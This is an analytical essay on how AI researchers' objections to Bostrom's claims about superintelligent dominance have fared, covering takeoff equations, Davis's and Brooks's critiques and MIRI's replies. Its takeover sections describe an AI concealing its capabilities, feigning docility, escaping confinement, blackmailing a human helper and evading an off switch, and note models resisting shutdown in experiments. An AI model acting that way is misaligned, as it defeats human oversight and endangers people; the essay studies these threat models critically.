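# AI researchers' objections to superintelligent dominance after 2014, and how they fared

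## What Bostrom claimed about machine power, and what the critics denied

A superintelligence is an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. The term became widely used mostly because of *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that such a machine could gain power over humanity that people could not take back. Several established AI researchers disagreed. Some doubted that such machines were anywhere near, but the more interesting objections were that even if one were built, its intelligence would not be enough to give it control of the world.

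Bostrom starts with gorillas, which are stronger than people but whose fate now depends more on people than on themselves. He traces this to a fairly small difference in brains that let humans pass on what they learned, so that knowledge and tools accumulated over generations. He thinks a machine with a further advantage of the same sort would be "potentially extremely powerful", because it could accumulate knowledge, invent and plan faster and better than people do. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group, one participant asked why human dominance should be attributed to general intelligence, when improvements in storing and communicating information might explain it just as well. Bostrom's partial answer is that a machine could acquire humanity's accumulated knowledge by reading it. He imagines one that masters the contents of the Library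 of Congress within a few weeks.

### Takeoff and the decisive lead

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees or dolphins. Bostrom treats the three forms as equivalent for most purposes because any one of them could eventually build the other two.

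Bostrom uses "takeoff" to mean the passage from a machine about as capable as an ordinary adult to one far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom considers a slow takeoff improbable because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, including their own successors, so that each gain helps produce the next. He recounts an argument made in 1965 by the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any person at all such activities would design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

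The book gives this a mathematical form. Let $I$ be the system's intelligence, $O$ the "optimization power" (the design effort going into it, weighted by quality) and $R$ the "recalcitrance", meaning how hard the system is to improve. Then

$dI/dt = O/R$

If the machine supplies all the effort, so that $O = I$, and recalcitrance stays at a constant $k$, growth is exponential. In Bostrom's second example, people outside the machine supply a constant effort $c$, and recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, $R = 1/I$, which gives $dI/dt = cI$. He sets $c$ so that capacity doubles every 18 months, about the historical rate for computing. At the "crossover", the machine begins to contribute more than everybody else put together. Total effort is now $c + I$, the equation becomes $dI/dt = (c + I)I$, and the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the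 crossover, and at 18 months the formula gives an infinite value.

Bostrom does not believe growth would become infinite, since physical limits on computing would slow it first. He offers both cases "for illustration only" and claims just that the feedback strongly tends to make takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. That caution is sensible, because the explosive result depends on the assumption $R = 1/I$, and Bostrom concedes that nobody yet knows the shape of the recalcitrance curve near human level and that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded". The numerator is open to doubt too. Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a largely admiring review of the book, reports that the researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between funding for a technology and how fast it then improves.

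The speed of takeoff matters to Bostrom chiefly because it affects how far the first project gets ahead of the second. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. If takeoff lasts days, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects can go through it at once without any of them gaining such a lead. Bostrom grants that imitation, taxation and anti-monopoly law all hold a leader back, though he suspects that rivals who fall too far behind lose the ability to copy. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, finds a runaway leader hard to imagine. He thinks "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many separate mental modules, so there is no one place to improve it.

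### Six superpowers

Bostrom points out that even if we knew a future system had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could accomplish. It might only be a bundle of tricks for solving IQ questions. He therefore lists six tasks that would matter to anyone seeking power, and says that a system that sufficiently excels at one of them has the corresponding "superpower".

| Cognitive superpower | Skills | What a machine could gain by it |
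|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | Higher intelligence, and through it the other five |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, reached against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, rhetoric, persuasion | Human helpers, release from confinement, sway over states and organisations |
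| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | Computing power, money, escape, control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies, such as biotechnology | Weapons, surveillance, colonies in space |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | Wealth, and the influence and hardware that wealth buys |

The standard is relative and high. Strategizing, social manipulation and hacking require skill well above that of the rivals, targets or security experts on the other side. The remaining three require ability that substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. So, as Bostrom says, at most one agent can hold a given superpower at any time. The definitions also contain a good part of the conclusion, though he does not dwell on this, because a machine that out-researches the rest of the world is powerful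 almost by definition. It remains an open question whether a machine much cleverer than any individual person would be in that position.

### How a takeover might go

Bostrom next imagines a superintelligence without peers seizing power in four phases, leaving aside for now why it would want to.

In the first phase, which he calls pre-criticality, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve its own intelligence, though its programmers do most of that work at the start. In the second, recursive self-improvement, the machine becomes better at designing AI than the programmers are. Its abilities grow rapidly, and it acquires intelligence amplification and then the other superpowers.

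In the third phase, covert preparation, the machine works out a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become and may pretend to be docile. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades a gatekeeper to connect it to the Internet or breaks out by hacking. Once online, it can collect computing power and money. It reaches the physical world by taking over robots and automated laboratories, persuading people to carry out physical tasks for it, or paying for services.

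Overt implementation begins when the machine is strong enough not to need secrecy. It might strike first, killing everyone with a weapon it has designed and spread in secret. If the weapon copies itself, a microscopic stock would be enough. Or the machine might be so safe from interference that it doesn't need to target people, who die because it covers the planet with solar panels, reactors and computing centres, perhaps within days or weeks. Bostrom also mentions routes such as hijacking political processes or manipulating financial markets, but he suspects they would be unnecessarily slow for a machine able to build its own equipment at molecular scale.

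The best-known illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI. Bostrom retells it as the "mail-ordered DNA scenario":

1. The machine cracks the protein folding problem, the problem of how a chain of amino acids folds into a working shape, well enough to write DNA sequences for proteins that do particular jobs.
2. It emails the sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order and ship the products by courier.
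3. It finds somebody on the Internet whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into receiving the vials and mixing them as instructed.
4. The proteins assemble themselves into a crude molecular machine that takes further instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
5. That device builds a better one, which builds a better one again, until the machine has mature nanotechnology, the ability to manufacture things atom by atom.

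In Bostrom's analysis, the molecular design in the first step and the climb in the last step require the technology research superpower, while finding a gullible stranger takes only the skill of an ordinary swindler. One human helper would probably be enough. "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands", he writes, and much of the later dispute is about whether that is true. The scenario leaves out most of the delays, costs and failures that lie between knowing how to do something and doing it. The only delay it puts a number on is the 72-hour turnaround that some laboratories advertise. It includes no bad batches, and no months in which the crude device fails to do what the design promised.

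Objections to the details of Bostrom's scenario have limited force, however, because he calls those details unknowable. He says that a concrete story can at best set a lower limit on how quickly a superintelligence could get its way, since the superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could. This is a fair point about chess players and may be one about superintelligences, but it makes his claim hard to test, because the failure of any particular plan would not count against it.

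### What he hedged, and who objected

The book is more tentative than its reputation suggests. Bostrom writes in the preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", and he says he is not arguing that a breakthrough is close. He thinks it "somewhat likely" that machine superintelligence will arrive sometime this century. He also qualifies the scenario itself. For example, he accepts that better computer security might make the machine's rise harder, though he doubts that this would change the outcome.

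Three critics took up the question of power at some length.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who works on common-sense reasoning, reviewed Bostrom's book in October 2014. In the review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, he denied, among other things, that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power.

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who co-founded iRobot and once directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, he argued that a future machine without stated limits is no different from magic, and that people deploy new technology far more slowly than forecasters expect.

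Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was the first chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. He argued in a December 2014 essay that intelligence is not the same as autonomy, and in a 2020 essay that clear warning signs would come before any superintelligence.

Davis and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, disagreed about how much Bostrom claims. Davis reads him as assuming that great intelligence brings "virtual omnipotence". MIRI replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom does not say intelligence can be infinite or produce omnipotence. MIRI is right about the wording, since Bostrom's machines are limited by the speed of light and the physics of computation, and their power depends on who opposes them. But he does expect a superintelligence with a decisive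 strategic advantage to have "immense powers", enough to determine humanity's future, and a critic can reject that claim without attributing the word "omnipotence" to him.

### Capability, power and timing

Much of the argument since 2014 has gone wrong because people have not separated three kinds of claim. A capability claim is about what machines will be able to do, such as design working proteins to order. A power claim is about how much control over the world such an ability would bring. Yudkowsky makes one when his story moves from proteins in a beaker to weapons that nobody can resist. A timing claim is about when something will happen, such as Bostrom's "sometime in this century".

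An objection can fail on one of these points and hold on another. Imagine a critic who wrote in 2014 that no machine would beat human experts at finding security flaws for fifty years, and that such a machine could not hold a power grid because the operators would disconnect it. If the machine arrives after ten years, the critic was badly wrong about timing, but the argument about the operators is unaffected. The doubts that Brundage collects also need to be judged separately. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, suggested that AI might run into a wall of complexity and leave us with computers about as smart as people but quicker to look things up. Sufficiently capable machines would refute that doubt, but they would not refute Hanson, who can accept very capable machines and still deny that one project will leave the rest of the world behind. Brundage also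 complains of newspaper pieces that tried to debunk the worry by pointing to the weakness of current systems. That weakness bears on timing at most, and Bostrom had already allowed for a wait of decades.

The three overlap when it comes to friction, because a delay can also affect who holds power. If a machine needs five years to build its factories and its rivals catch up in that time, it loses its decisive lead, and with it the power. Bostrom's own argument depends on this link, since he cares about the speed of takeoff mainly for its effect on who ends up in control.

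All the available evidence comes from machines less capable than those Bostrom wrote about. AI researchers do not agree that any system in existence in October 2026 is a superintelligence in his sense, which the working definition that Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, put to him in an interview describes as an intellect far ahead of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". People can observe only how much power has followed from machines that outdo experts at some tasks and not at others, while human rivals and defenders can still oppose them. This evidence can count against the critics more easily than against Bostrom. If a machine well short of superintelligence already meets little friction, that weakens any objection that relied on friction, because a smarter machine would presumably meet no more of it. But if friction stops the weaker machine, Bostrom can reply that a far smarter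 one would find a way round it, and nobody can yet check whether he is right.

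## Ernest Davis: more intelligence need not mean more power

Davis opens his review by calling Bostrom's account of the possible routes to superhuman intelligence the best survey of that material he has seen. He later agrees that a general artificial intelligence would be dangerous, and he would even accept rules that stopped AI research far short of human level. But he rejects the middle of the argument, where Bostrom moves from a very intelligent machine to one that could, in Davis's words, "easily resist and outsmart the united efforts of eight billion people". The journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed the review in January 2015, and MIRI published its reply a month later.

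### Intelligence as a single quantity

Davis first attacks Bostrom's equation for takeoff, in which one number, $I$, stands for the machine's intelligence. He expects Bostrom to defend this as a simplification, but he thinks the conclusion depends on it, especially the expectation that machines will pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. Computers have properties that a single number can measure, such as processing speed and memory size. But nobody knows how these relate to intelligence, and they seem to have little to do with why some people are cleverer than others.

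Bostrom has another reason to expect a quick passage, which he takes from Yudkowsky. The difference between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between a man and a mouse, so a machine that has gone from mouse to man should soon reach Einstein. Davis accepts the comparison but not the inference. He argues that because Einsteins are rare, we know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the mental processes everybody shares, so even this small step could take a long time.

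MIRI replies that Bostrom never needed a single number for intelligence, citing a passage where he suggests describing a mind by a profile of abilities. It then gives the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument, which avoids the word "intelligence". Suppose people can build systems that program better than people do, and those systems can build still better programmers. Suppose also that skill at programming tends to go with skill at other kinds of reasoning. Then all of these skills should grow explosively unless something gets in the way.

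Chalmers's version gets rid of the single number but relies on an empirical claim, that programming skill will bring the other skills along with it, which MIRI itself lists among the open questions. A machine might become a superb programmer but remain a mediocre judge of people. *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a reader more sympathetic to Bostrom, concedes that the chapter on takeoff would have been stronger with several dimensions. Its author still predicts a fast takeoff unless all the abilities that matter for further progress run into roadblocks. That is right if one ability can substitute for another, but if a project needs all of them, a single blocked ability is enough to hold up the rest.

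Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, pressed harder on Chalmers. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argued that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how one does the task. Neural networks had recently become much better at recognising speech, he pointed out, and this hadn't improved the learning algorithms, which people still had to improve by hand. The example has dated, since AI systems now do some of the work of AI research. His point about diminishing returns has dated less. If each gain is half the size of the one before, a machine can improve itself infinitely many times and never get beyond double its starting level:

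$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} + \dots = 2$

Walsh doesn't claim to know that returns will shrink at this rate. Like Bostrom's equation, his series shows what would follow from an assumption about how hard the next improvement will be.

### Elephants, mice and chimpanzees

Davis denies that machines far more intelligent than people would have to be correspondingly more powerful. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small advantage in brains over gorillas gave humans an enormous advantage in power. Davis replies that brains had grown much more in size and complexity before humans appeared than they did in the last step, without a comparable gain in the animals' power. Bostrom expects the relation of a superintelligence to us to be like ours to a mouse, but Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a vastly bigger brain than a mouse but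 does not control whether mice thrive.

The elephant may not be a good example. According to the forum post, Davis confuses intelligence with brain size. Davis himself had written a few lines earlier that we have no useful measure of intelligence across animals, so he can't be sure that elephants are much more intelligent than mice in any way that matters for power. But Bostrom's comparison also begins with brains, so it has the same problem.

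The comparison with animals most plausibly suggests that power doesn't rise smoothly with intelligence. Brains grew for a very long time with little effect, and then one small step changed a great deal. Bostrom explains that step by saying that humans became able to pass on what they learned, which sounds like a threshold. There may or may not be another threshold above us. Davis's argument is a good reason to stop extrapolating from gorillas, but it doesn't show that the next step will be harmless.

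MIRI gives two answers to Davis's point about animals. The first is that the gap between AI and humans will be much larger than any gap between mammals. Light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals, and transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire, so Bostrom thinks a millionfold speed-up over the brain is physically possible. This only partly meets the objection, because Davis wanted to know how much power such a gap in speed would bring. MIRI's second and better answer is that natural selection would have had great difficulty producing a mind that can copy itself or edit its own workings, so the absence of such minds from nature is weak evidence about what they could do.

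MIRI also objects to the word "necessarily" in Davis's account of what Bostrom assumes. If "intelligence" means the ability to solve practical problems and shape the future, then more of it brings more power by definition. MIRI says Bostrom never claimed that intelligence in any other sense always rises together with power. His argument also doesn't require an omnipotent AI, since humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees despite being weak in many ways.

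The comparison with chimpanzees does answer the "omnipotence" objection, but it also supports Davis a little, because no individual human has that decisive advantage. An unarmed person alone among chimpanzees is in danger. The advantage belongs to societies that accumulated tools over thousands of generations, and a machine would also have to get its tools from somewhere.

### A genius in a Neolithic village

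Davis put this more vividly in *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. He said Bostrom and Yudkowsky have the idea that "if you're smart enough you get to be God". He then imagined putting a genius from 2019 into a Neolithic village, where the villagers could kill him no matter how intelligent he was or how much he knew.

His interviewer, Robert Long, recalled someone replying to the review that a visitor to ancient Rome could gain a lot of power just by knowing things the Romans didn't. AI Impacts added a note correcting his account. In MIRI's actual example, the traveller goes back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge *and technologies* he wants.

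A traveller who arrives with rifles and antibiotics might well end up in charge. If he only knows how a rifle works, he needs good steel, machine tools, gunpowder and a workforce to make one, and his neighbours have years in which to get rid of him. Davis's example is almost entirely about these obstacles, most of which MIRI's example leaves out.

Yet Davis's comparison makes a machine look easier to stop than it might be. The genius has one body, which everyone in the village can see, while a program can exist in thousands of copies and would start out in a society that already has laboratories, factories and courier services. Davis also assumes that the villagers would want to kill the genius, but if he cures their children they may prefer to make him chief. Researchers now have some evidence on how well a machine can win people over. Davis does show that intelligence doesn't protect its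 owner at the start. Bostrom would agree, since the machine in his takeover scenario spends the third phase hiding.

The forum post quotes Bostrom's answer to the related question of why no government or corporation has conquered the world, given that each is already a kind of collective intelligence. He argues that large organisations lose much of their advantage to bureaucracy, leaks, and employees whose goals differ from their employer's, whereas the modules of a single AI system need not have separate preferences. If he is right, this is a real advantage, but it only removes problems inside the organisation. The genius's problems with steel and neighbours were external.

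### What running faster buys

Davis discusses speed in only a couple of sentences. He argues that if machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can still do anything B can do, but takes ten times as long. He concludes that "all that running faster does is to save you time".

MIRI replies that saving time is exactly what Bostrom is worried about. It imagines a small community of artificial scientists who are no better than human ones except that they think a million times faster. They would make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour, 2,700 years in a day and 250,000 years in three months. The forum post gives the example of a company that acquires a potion that makes its employees work ten times faster. The post's author thinks such a company would take over the world unless the potion leaked or a rival bought it.

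Davis is right about what A can eventually do, but MIRI has the stronger argument on this point, because in a contest the slower side doesn't get the extra time. A codebreaker who needs ten days to read the orders for tomorrow's attack may be as able as one who needs a single day, but only the faster one is useful.

Walsh has a different objection to speed, which is that it won't turn one kind of mind into another. Adapting an idea from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, he says that "a faster thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess". Davis's two machines support the same conclusion, since a fast dog can't learn chess if a slow one couldn't learn it in unlimited time.

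But MIRI's example starts with scientists. Once a machine can do what a competent researcher does, a million years of its work is a million years of competent research, and the comparison with a dog no longer applies. Walsh can hardly deny that such machines are possible, since he predicts superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years in the same article. The dog is a good argument against reaching that level through faster chips alone, but it doesn't address how much power a superintelligence would have.

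Walsh also doubts that a higher clock speed can bypass the many years of experience and training that human intelligence depends on. A machine can quickly read the books that supply some of this experience, but other experience comes from doing something and waiting to see what happens, and a faster processor doesn't shorten that wait.

### How much of the work is thinking

Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a project takes ten years. A share $p$ of that time goes on thinking, which includes reading, calculating, designing and deciding what to try next. The remaining share, $1-p$, goes on physical work, such as building equipment, growing cells or waiting to see whether a part wears out. Assume that the two don't overlap. If thinking becomes $s$ times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes

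$10\left(\frac{p}{s} + 1 - p\right)$ years,

so it speeds up by a factor of

$\frac{1}{p/s + (1-p)}$

As $s$ grows without limit, $p/s$ approaches 0 and the factor approaches $1/(1-p)$. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster.

| Share of thinking, $p$ | Physical work left over | Speed-up if thought is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thought takes no time |
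|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 years | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 1 year | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 0.99 | about 5 weeks | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 0.999 | less than 4 days | 9.9 times | 1,000 times |

At $p = 0.5$, a machine a million times faster than a person finishes the five years of thinking in under three minutes, but the project still takes five years. A machine only ten times faster would save nearly as much time. At $p = 0.99$, the million-times-faster machine finishes the project in about five weeks.

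So the dispute about speed depends largely on $p$, which neither Davis nor MIRI estimates. MIRI comes closest when it says that advances which would have taken us tens of thousands of years "can be ours by Tuesday". Ten thousand years of technological progress could fit into four days only if physical work took up no more than about a millionth of those years, or if the machine found a way to do without most of it. That is hard to believe of any technology that people have to build and test. MIRI more or less admits this in a footnote, where it says that if a breakthrough requires a huge particle accelerator, the resources needed to build the accelerator may be a more important limit than the machine's speed of thought.

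The value of $p$ also varies a great deal between fields, since proving a theorem is almost all thinking while a clinical trial is mostly waiting. A speed-up measured in programming therefore can't be applied to medicine without comparing how much of each job is thinking.

The second unknown, which gives Bostrom his best reply, is how much physical work a project needs. The formula holds this fixed, but a cleverer planner might need less of it. If better planning divides the physical work by $k$, the limit becomes $k/(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$, a planner that thought infinitely fast and also cut the five years of physical work to one would speed the project up tenfold, compared with twofold from infinitely fast thought alone. Human researchers already shorten physical work this way when they choose a more informative experiment, simulate a design before building it, or run twenty tests side by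 side instead of one after another.

It is much harder to say how large $k$ can get. Running twenty tests side by side takes twenty sets of equipment. A simulation is only as good as the measurements behind it, and somebody has to make those. Some steps can't begin until others have finished, however clever the person in charge. But a fair number of the experiments in a typical project are probably unnecessary, though nobody knows how many. Davis's remarks about elephants suggest that he would expect $k$ to be small, and Bostrom plainly expects it to be enormous, but in 2015 neither had any measurements to base an estimate on.

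A small speed-up might still matter for power, because Bostrom cares about the lead over rivals. A project that takes five years instead of ten finishes five years ahead of an equally good rival without such a machine, which is a long lead in some industries. But during those five years, other people can see the factory being built and copy it, tax it or bomb it. MIRI makes a milder version of this point in the same footnote, saying that if equipment is the bottleneck, people will find it easier to monitor and regulate what the machine does.

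### The off switch and other precautions

Davis also recommends that the programs controlling power grids and nuclear weapons be conventional ones whose behaviour people understand very well. Their owners should protect them against sabotage by AI systems, but they already have to protect them against human saboteurs, and Davis thinks the two problems are "not very different". He adds that nobody should write a program that believes it may spend all the world's resources on some goal, and that every machine should have an off switch.

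The first piece of advice is sensible and fairly cheap, but it only works if the owners follow it, and they may be tempted by a clever program that runs the grid for less money. The comparison with human saboteurs is more doubtful, because it holds only while machines attack with roughly human skill. *The Problem*, MIRI's later position statement, predicts that strong AI systems will "fall well outside the human capability range", and if that's right the comparison fails. Even at human level, the comparison isn't very reassuring. Davis told AI Impacts in 2019 that cybercrime and the insecurity of household devices connected to the Internet were far more urgent dangers than a runaway AI, which implies that defences against people were already poor. AI agents have since broken into real computer networks.

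In the same interview he named some machines that people shouldn't build at all, such as robots that can reproduce themselves cheaply. He compared them to the rabbits that settlers brought to Australia, which had no predators and became a plague. Such a robot needn't be intelligent, and Davis thinks superintelligence would make one harder to build. So he believes that more intelligence need not bring more power, and that a fairly stupid machine could do a great deal of damage.

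Davis considers an off switch "very easily done", since people build the machine. He suggests putting a device inside the robot, where the robot can't reach it, that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal.

The forum post lists ways a machine could get around an off switch. It could behave well until it can kill everyone before they reach the switch, or until it learns where the switch is. It could build a second AI with the same goals and no switch. Or it could make itself so useful to the world's infrastructure that switching it off becomes unthinkable.

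Most of these ways assume that the machine is already extremely capable, which Davis disputes. The last one doesn't, and it's the most worrying because people often get into that position with ordinary software. Davis accepted it himself in 2019. He still said it "is not really all that difficult" to design an AI that can't stop people from turning it off, but he made exceptions for a machine that controls something too important to interrupt, such as the power grid, and for one that malicious people had designed to resist. His own advice about conventional programs deals with the first exception, if people follow it. In his review, he addresses the second only with the hope that laws might stop such people.

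Davis was also thinking of a robot, which has a body where a grenade could be hidden. Cutting the power to one computer is easy, but it doesn't stop a copy of the program on another computer that nobody knows about. In later laboratory experiments, some AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down, which at least means that "very easily done" was too confident.

Davis thinks ethics is easy too, or at least "one of the easier problems facing AI". He would give the machine a list of admirable people, all dead so that it can't manipulate them, and tell it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He says a master manipulator would need a good understanding of morality anyway, and he doesn't see why it would be hard to make a machine with that understanding comply. MIRI replies that one can understand a motive without sharing it. Davis's own example supports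 MIRI, because a successful confidence trickster understands his victims' morals very well and has no intention of living by them. The forum post's author rather likes Davis's rule, but asks who could know what the admirable dead would have thought of puzzles they never faced, such as whether to send out tiny robots with morphine for suffering wild animals. Still, the rule is only a minimum standard against extermination and enslavement, and it isn't obviously worse than asking a machine to discover a higher morality for itself, which Davis thinks would be dangerous because we might not survive what it decided.

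### Machines without understanding

Davis was also unworried because AI didn't work very well. *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis, 2013) reviewed what the best programs could do. One sorted pictures of birds into ducks, herons, hawks, owls and songbirds with a precision of about 40%. Wolfram Alpha, a system that answers questions from a huge store of data and formulas, could give the distance between Jupiter and Mars on a particular day in 1604, but couldn't answer whether a lunar eclipse is ever followed by a solar eclipse the next day. (It never is, because a lunar eclipse needs a full moon and a solar eclipse needs a new moon.) No program could work out that if you pour a bottle of milk into a pitcher and the pitcher overflows, the bottle is bigger than the pitcher.

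Davis called this missing ability "real-world reasoning" and linked it to power, since most visions of runaway machine intelligence involve mastery of science and technology. He argued that a machine that can't answer the eclipse question doesn't understand science and will almost certainly be limited in what it can design. He noticed that programs tended to improve until they reached a plateau well below human performance. He compared the attempt to reach human level with work on fusion reactors, as a gamble with large potential benefits. He acknowledged that a conceptual breakthrough might change everything, but said he had no way to guess how likely one was.

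He used the Winograd schema, a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, as an example of what machines couldn't do. In "I poured milk from the bottle to the cup until it was full", "it" means the cup, but if "full" is changed to "empty", "it" means the bottle. Grammar is no help, so a program seems to need some knowledge of pouring. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, reports that several language models had passed 90% on such problems by 2019. Their developers had trained them further on problems of the same kind, so the test may have been easier than it looked. But in *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence* (2023), Davis wrote that systems based on language models were "unquestionably" the most powerful and general publicly available technology for commonsense reasoning, though they were still unreliable.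 The models of 2026 are much more capable than the ones he was describing.

This was a claim about capability, and most of it no longer holds. Davis's argument about power remains, since it never depended on that claim. A machine that understands pouring, eclipses and the rest of physics can still be slowed by physical processes, such as concrete setting.

In 2019, Davis told AI Impacts that he would be surprised if AI reached human level across the board within fifty years. He put the chance that autonomous AI would become one of our major problems within two hundred years at less than one in a hundred. Slow progress alone can't explain such a low number, because the second forecast covers another 150 years in which human-level AI might exist. He must also have been confident that people could control it. He was far more worried about misuse, and thought it fairly likely that people would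 cause serious harm with AI. In *Rebooting AI*, published that year, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared fear of a takeover to worrying about traffic accidents in the fourteenth century, when people would have done better to think about hygiene. Turck quotes the passage in *AI's Trust Problem*.

When Long asked what would change his mind, Davis mentioned startling progress on understanding, such as a program that could read a simple story or watch a film and answer questions about it. Such progress would shorten his timeline and make the problem harder. He also mentioned the discovery that some kinds of AI system inherently turn toward purposes of their own, which he thought wildly unlikely, and a rush by people to develop such systems without control.

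Davis has continued to write about what machines can't do. His publication list, which runs to July 2025, includes a January 2025 article with Marcus, "AI still lacks 'common' sense, 70 years later", and several others on language models' mistakes in mathematics. Judging by their titles, none of his publications since 2019 is about whether more intelligence would bring more power.

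## Rodney Brooks: unlimited machines are magic, and deployment is slow

Brooks has published more than forty dated predictions about technology and scores them publicly every January, whereas Davis only gave a couple of rough forecasts in an interview. Brooks has also spent much of his career building and selling robots, so he usually speaks from experience when he says a machine will take a long time to get out of the laboratory.

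### A tool, not a threat

In November 2014, a month after Davis's review, Brooks published *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* on the website Robohub. He was answering warnings about malevolent machines in a run of press articles and from some prominent people who worked in technology but not in AI. He doesn't mention Bostrom in the essay. Brooks thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent machines "anytime in the next few hundred years".

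Brooks thought people had mistaken real progress in one part of AI for progress in the whole field. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple artificial neurons on examples, could tell whether a picture showed a cat. But the program had no concept of what a cat was, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and it had no goals of its own. He thought the Roomba, the vacuum cleaner from his former company iRobot, was perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world. It starts on schedule, finds its way around furniture that somebody has moved, and circles over a patch of floor for as long as its sensors detect dirt. But even the Roomba can't tell a person from any other obstacle, and it has no concept of a house.

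Brooks argued that a malevolent AI could succeed only if it had a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could "out manipulate people", and enough insight into humans to outwit them. He thought each of these was much harder than landing a winged aircraft on a tree branch, which engineers had only recently managed after more than a century of flight. With spectacular luck, he thought, researchers might build an AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years, but he expected the full work to take centuries.

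He supported this with a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who had analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, and people tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were writing. Brooks concluded that everybody was guessing. That's a fair reading, but it applies equally to him, because he can't know that human-level AI is centuries away if the time scale is "a completely open question", as he says.

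The essay also addresses a slightly different danger from Bostrom's, because Brooks assumes that a machine would have to intend evil towards people, while Bostrom's machine could kill everybody without ill will. Bostrom's machine would still have to understand people well enough to overcome them, so correcting Brooks's assumption removes only part of his list.

The items on Brooks's list have since progressed unevenly. Machines now discuss human motives fluently, and AI agents have broken into real computer networks, but Brooks himself says robot hands have hardly improved. Whether a machine needs hands of its own therefore matters a good deal. Brooks wrote "and/or other tools", which covers hired people, and they are more dexterous than any robot. Bostrom's machine relies on one, a stranger who mixes vials for money.

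### Newton's iPhone

The argument about magic comes from *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, which MIT Technology Review published in 2017. Brooks starts from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's saying that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. He imagines bringing Isaac Newton from the late 17th century to the chapel of his old Cambridge college today and handing him an iPhone. Newton watches a film of the English countryside, hears church music he knows, and looks through his own annotated copy of the *Principia*.

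Newton had split sunlight with a prism and invented calculus, but he couldn't explain the phone or know the limits of what it could do. He knew nothing about electricity and had no reason to think of a battery, so he might suppose that the phone would work forever, as a prism does. Since it gives light without fire, he might also suppose that it could turn lead into gold.

Brooks thinks that people who fear artificial general intelligence (by which he means autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world) are in Newton's position. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, so nobody knows its limits, and in debate it "quickly becomes magical, powerful without limit". When he expresses doubt, people tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, which he says is not an argument. He calls such claims a matter of faith, because no evidence could refute a claim about a thing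 with no known limits, and adds that "nothing in the universe is without limit".

Brooks's argument that unlimited machines are magic is a good objection to Bostrom's expectation that a superintelligence would find a better plan than any human could. A believer can answer any obstacle a critic names by saying that the machine would get around it, without saying how.

Brooks's objection is much weaker against claims that name a mechanism. A biologist can check the mail-ordered DNA story step by step, and may find that some steps work and others don't. The charge of magic applies mostly to the last step, from a crude device to mature nanotechnology.

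Brooks's appeal to limits is weaker than his complaint about mechanisms. He is surely right that physics and engineering limit how capable a machine can become. But that limit protects people only if it is below the level of ability a machine would need to overpower humanity. The existence of a limit doesn't show that it is that low, just as a cheap car has a limited top speed but still beats every runner alive over a mile.

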